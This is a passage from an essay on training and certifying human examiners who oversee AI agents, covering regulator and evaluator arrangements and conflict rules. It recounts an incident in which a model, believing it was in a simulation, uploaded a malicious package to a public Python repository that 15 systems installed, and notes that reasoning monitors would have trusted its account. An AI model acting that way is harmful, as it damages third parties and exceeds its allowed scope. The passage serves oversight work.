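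The FCA is also developing AI agents to help it supervise transaction reports from about 9,000 smaller firms. Its supervisors will have to oversee those agents, so they will face some of the same problems as staff at the firms they regulate. That experience could make them better examiners, especially if the FCA records what they miss.

Examiners could also come from the organisations that evaluate AI systems. Conrad Stosz, whom Bot Mutiny describes as a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now works at the AI oversight lab Transluce. After Anthropic's October report, he called for independent verification of AI systems, which is the kind of work Transluce does. Moves like his spread scarce knowledge between government and evaluators, but a regulator needs to know where its examiners have worked and where they hope to work next.

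### An examining body's first year

The first examiners need access to current models from several developers, on a closed network where they can plant faults. They also need to know how those models have failed. Anthropic's agreement with METR would be a useful pattern. It lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can agree to extend it. An examining body would need a more permanent agreement, because a developer that disliked its questions could decline to renew a short one.

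Incident records can supply many of the exercises. In one of the four incidents that Anthropic reported in September, staff had told Claude Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The model, which kept writing that it was in a simulation, uploaded a malicious package to a public Python repository, and 15 systems installed it.

Anthropic has published the transcript. An examiner could show it to a candidate one action at a time and ask when she would stop the model. The right answer is fairly clear now that everyone knows the internet was real. A candidate who believes the model's account will let it continue. Anthropic found that its new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have made this mistake.

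A published transcript is better for training than for examinations, since candidates can study it beforehand. For examinations, the body would also need unpublished incidents, including near misses. Companies will be more willing to share these if the body keeps company names confidential, but it should publish the kinds of failure it sees so that overseers elsewhere can learn from them.

A rule on conflicts of interest should take effect before the first examination. It could bar examiners from assessing their colleagues or anyone who works for a competitor of their employer, and require them to declare shares in any AI developer. Developers' staff could explain how a model failed but not vote on the pass mark. The fee should be the same whether the candidate passes or fails, and the certifying body should publish its pass rates.

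The certifying body should set a date for review, perhaps twelve months after the first certificate. The founders would lose their right to examine on that date unless they had passed the same test as everyone else. The review could compare how well founders and newcomers catch errors that neither group has seen before. Suppose twenty founders catch 80% of the errors on average and twenty newcomers catch 70%, with standard deviations of 10 and 15 points. The gap would be about two and a half times its standard error, which is fair evidence that the founders know something useful. If there is no gap, the body should stop issuing certificates until it has a better test or better examiners.
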